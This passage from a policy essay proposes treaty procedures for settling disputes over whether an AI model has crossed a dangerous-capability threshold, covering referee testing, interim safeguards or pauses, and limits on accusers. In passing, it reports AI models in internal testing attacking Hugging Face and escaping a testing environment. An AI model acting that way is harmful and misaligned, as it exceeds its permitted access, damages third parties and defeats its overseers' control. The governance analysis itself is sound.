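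The AI Office may also struggle to check a provider's answers. Shortly before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. In a treaty dispute, a referee laboratory would do much of this checking.

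### A timetable for the invented case

If the parties have already agreed on a panel, a referee laboratory and a testing protocol, a case could take about eight weeks:

| Step | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Days 1–3 | The developer's state deposits the weights, and the panel records their hash |
| Agree the question | Week 1 | The panel words the question after hearing both sides |
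| Exchange methods | Week 2 | The laboratories swap code, settings and transcripts, and grade each other's runs |
| Run the referee test | Weeks 3–6 | The referee runs both packages on the deposited weights |
| Hear both sides | Week 7 | Each side answers the results in writing and questions the other's experts |
| Issue the finding | Week 8 | The members vote, and the panel publishes its report |

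The deposit should start on the first day, before the panel has settled the question, because a developer can delete a checkpoint or train it further within hours. If the two sides can't agree on the question within a week, the panel should set it and record their objections. Otherwise a state could block the case by rejecting every wording.

The exchange of methods may make the referee test unnecessary. If the home laboratory looks at the challenger's transcripts and accepts that the model solved the tasks within the agreed budget, the panel can go straight to the hearing and finish in about four weeks.

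If a case needs a test, the referee should have four weeks, in line with the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators. The runs may take only a few days if the tasks run in parallel, but the referee needs the rest of the time to install both packages, check them on an older model and repeat anything that fails. A joint test, with staff from both laboratories working at one site, could be faster because they could settle questions about the set-up immediately. It could also stall if one side obstructed it, so rivals should use the referee unless both ask for a joint test.

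Both sides should receive the referee's results at the same time. The people who ran the test should answer questions at the hearing but not vote on the finding. Similarly, under the EU regulation, if the Commission asks a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether that work could affect the member's impartiality in a current panel task and, if so, give the task to someone else.

Eight weeks would be very fast for an international dispute but slow compared with model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 within about ten weeks. OpenAI took about as long to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If a challenger spends four weeks testing a new model before filing a complaint, the finding will come about twelve weeks after the release, when the next model is probably already on sale.

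The finding would still be useful, because the presumption against later checkpoints would cover a successor trained from the same weights. For a successor with new weights, the panel could let the challenger add it to the case and run the same test on it, without restarting the case from the first week. The treaty could also require the referee to test models before release if their predecessors came close to the threshold. Any later dispute would start from a score that both sides had reason to trust, but every such release would have to wait for the test.

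Some evidence, such as a new uplift trial, would take too long to gather for a panel to report in week eight. The panel would have to rely on older trials and faster tests, even if that led to a finding of "not determined".

### Three options for the waiting period

The choice of interim rule depends partly on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a model is too dangerous to continue with, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". While the evidence is incomplete, a model would normally stay available under the first view and be withheld under the second.

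Leaving the model unrestricted during the case protects a developer that may have done nothing wrong, but it gives the developer's state a reason to drag out the case until the model is obsolete. The developer could also publish the weights before the case is decided, and they could not then be recalled.

A pause on release prevents that, but it also keeps the model from security staff who would use it to find and repair flaws, and the developer can still run the model internally. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU's investigation has raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Any interim order should therefore apply to internal use as well. It should also have an end date, unlike the pauses on training in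 the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, which last until the agency considers it safe to continue.

The third option is to keep the model available with the safeguards it would need if it had crossed the threshold. Companies have already done this voluntarily. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied the stronger safeguards because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. These safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests about such weapons. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection, and on the same day it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the extra safeguards.

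Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking, again without definitive evidence. In each case the company could release the product without first resolving a difficult argument about what the model could do.

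Safeguards can interfere with harmless work, as Fable 5.1's did on Terminal-Bench, and attackers may find ways around them. They also don't help once the weights are public, so an interim rule should delay the publication of disputed weights even if it lets the developer offer the model through its own interface.

Some invented figures show how the best option depends on the probability that the model has the ability. Suppose that an unrestricted model with the ability would cause $5 billion of damage during an eight-week case. Safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the damage, while a pause would cost $500 million and prevent all of it. In millions of dollars, safeguards are worth their cost if

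p > 50 / (0.8 × 5,000) ≈ 1.3%,

where p is the probability that the model has the ability. Moving from safeguards to a pause would cost another $450 million and prevent the remaining $1 billion of damage, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above 45%. If the safeguards were weak and prevented only 20% of the damage, a pause would become the better choice at about 11%. The panel can't know these amounts accurately, but the calculation shows why it should test the safeguards early in the case, before it has a firm view of the model's ability.

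A treaty could adapt the EU's backdating rule to encourage precaution without an order. If a state left a challenged model unrestricted and then lost the case, it would be held in breach from the date of the challenge. A state confident in its own tests could take that risk. The rule would not be enough for open weights or a model that could do severe damage within weeks, because a later penalty would not repair the harm.

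The accuser's actions need limits too. Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets a state take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotaging or bombing computing facilities, if it has credible evidence of prohibited development. These are meant as a last resort, but the article doesn't require the state to wait for a ruling. In the invented case, the challenger might regard its 46% as credible evidence, and the home state might regard an attack as an act of war. The treaty should forbid such actions over a disputed model while the case is pending and the developer's state complies with the interim order.

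### Accusations without good evidence

Interim measures give rivals a reason to make unfounded accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own precautions and could lift them, but under a treaty a competitor's government could trigger interim measures by filing a complaint. If a developer released a model every ten weeks and a rival challenged each one on release day, eight-week pauses would keep the developer's newest model off the market 80% of the time, even if the rival lost every case.

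A filing requirement would stop the weakest complaints. The challenger should have to submit a complete run that exceeds the decision limit, with the code, the transcripts and a list of all the other runs the challenger tried. Three panel members could check the file within the first week, and no interim measure would apply until they accepted it. A challenger without access to the weights may be unable to produce such a run, so it could instead offer other specific evidence, such as logs of a real attack, though suspicion alone would not be enough.

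The choice of measure matters even more. Eight weeks of extra safeguards would annoy some customers, but the developer could keep selling the model, so a rival would gain much less from a false accusation than if it led to a pause. A pause should require a separate decision that safeguards are inadequate. Every interim measure should lapse after eight weeks unless the panel renews it, and the panel should renew it if the developer's state has delayed the case. The order should also state that the panel has not yet made any finding against the model, since headlines will imply that it has.

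If the loser had to pay, a fee large enough to deter a rich state would keep poorer states from bringing honest cases, and a challenger could be charged for a reasonable case it lost because a score was just below the limit. The panel could instead charge the full cost only when the challenger hid results or ignored an obvious fault in its test. After two such cases, the challenger could still file complaints but would lose, for a year, the right to ask for interim measures.

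States with leading developers of their own also have a reason for restraint, because others can use the same rules against them. A state without such a developer doesn't face that risk, so the filing requirement and the penalties would have to do more to restrain it.
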